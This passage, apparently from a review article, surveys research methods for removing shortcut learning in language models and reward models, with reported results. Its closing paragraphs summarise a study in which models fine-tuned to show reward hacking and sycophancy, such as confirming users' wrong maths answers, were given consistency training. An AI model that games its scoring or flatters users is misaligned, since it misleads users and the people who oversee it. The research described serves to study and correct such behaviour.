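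Someone who only has the finished model can't look these proportions up, so Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the model assigns to each version's text. They use the estimates only if three checks suggest they are reliable, and otherwise weight the versions equally.

They tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on this occupation task, using *Bias in Bios*, and on grading solutions to maths problems. The shortcut in the maths task was a statement such as "I think this solution is correct". The training data had a 95% correlation between the shortcut and the label, and the test data reversed it. They fine-tuned some models to predict the whole text and others to predict only the label.

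The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task and fine-tuning | No correction | Averaging over edits | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths grading, whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths grading, label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
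| Occupation, label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Averaging was better than training on balanced data in one case, about equal in two and clearly worse in one. Training on balanced data gave better-calibrated probabilities in three of the four cases. Averaging did well for a method that needs neither labelled examples nor retraining, but the results also show that balancing the data works well when there is one known shortcut.

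The method also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. The score rose from 0.113 to 0.609 on maths grading, but only from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupations.

Its main limitation is that users have to know the shortcut and all its possible values, and be able to change it without affecting the correct answer. These conditions are easy to meet when the shortcut is a statement of opinion. Matton and colleagues used another language model, Claude Opus, to change the gender in biographies, and any proxy for gender that such an editor misses will remain in both versions. Like counterfactual data augmentation, the method is unsuitable for words such as "nobody" in NLI.

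Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, replace the potentially misleading words. Before both fine-tuning and testing, another language model identifies the events in a reasoning problem, and the researchers assign them random letters, so "Husbands set the alarm" might become "B = 1". They report that models with about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100 such examples, outperformed larger models and ordinary fine-tuning on tests of causal and logical reasoning. The method only suits tasks where the answer depends on the structure of the problem, since rewriting a film review this way would remove the evidence of its sentiment.

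### Reweighting by gradient and debiasing reward models

In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also reweight training examples, but they don't need a list of words. They compare each example's gradient with the gradient on a validation set that follows the true rule. They give an example less weight if the two gradients point in different directions, or if the example's gradient comes mostly from the final answer rather than the reasoning steps.

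Suppose the gradients have a similarity of −0.1, and 70% of the example's gradient comes from the answer. The method's thresholds are 0.3 and 50%, so the example's shortcut score is (0.3 + 0.1) + (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.6. Its weight is then exp(−3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.17.

The method also changes the direction of the gradients. On test examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 40.1% with reweighting alone and 87.9% with both changes. However, the formula for changing the direction sometimes seems to remove useful information, because when an example's gradient agrees only slightly with the validation gradient, the formula removes the part that agrees.

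These results come from artificial tasks and a model with 3.2 million parameters, one ten-thousandth the size of the largest model in the GRASP experiments. The method also used 500 validation examples free of the training data's bias, alongside 2,000 training examples. Cao and colleagues did not report how well a model would do if it also trained on those 500.

Language models can also learn shortcuts from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and scores the language model's answers during training. If people usually prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model may learn to reward agreement instead of accuracy.

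In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) tried to split the representation of a text into a part that depends on a known shortcut and a part that doesn't, and trained the reward model only on the second part. They proved that this separation is possible even when the shortcut is unknown, provided that several people judge the answers, no shortcut influences all of those people, and some other conditions hold. Their experiments covered only known shortcuts.

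In one experiment, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" mostly to preferred answers in the training data and varied this correlation in the tests. In another, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. Debiasing raised the reward models' worst-case accuracy across the tests from 47% to 63% in the first experiment and from 31% to 60% in the second. Guessing would score about 50%, so the debiased models were still not very accurate. Ng and colleagues built the reward models with components from BERT and GPT-2 but did not use them to train a language model.

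### Effects on untargeted shortcuts

The main experiments with these methods measured only one shortcut per dataset. GRASP and spectral truncation don't require anyone to name the shortcut, but the researchers evaluated them on shortcuts they already knew. The results therefore can't show whether a model switched to a different shortcut, as BERT did when Ravichander and colleagues gave it a second, hidden one. Serrano and colleagues' comparison of usual and unusual labels would also be a useful test, because it covers more than a hundred words at once.

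These results also come from the teams that developed the methods. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tests a related group of methods more independently. Consistency training trains a model to give similar answers to different versions of a prompt, or across repeated attempts. Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven consistency training methods proposed by other researchers, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

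Researchers tested consistency training on models they had fine-tuned to have one of four unwanted behaviours. To create a spurious correlation, they used restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" went with ratings of 3 or 4, then reversed the relationship in the test. Consistency training had little overall effect on this shortcut, but it generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored).

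But training models to be more consistent often made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced the models' tendency to confirm users' wrong answers to maths problems. A model that reliably agrees with its users is already consistent, so this training can strengthen that tendency.
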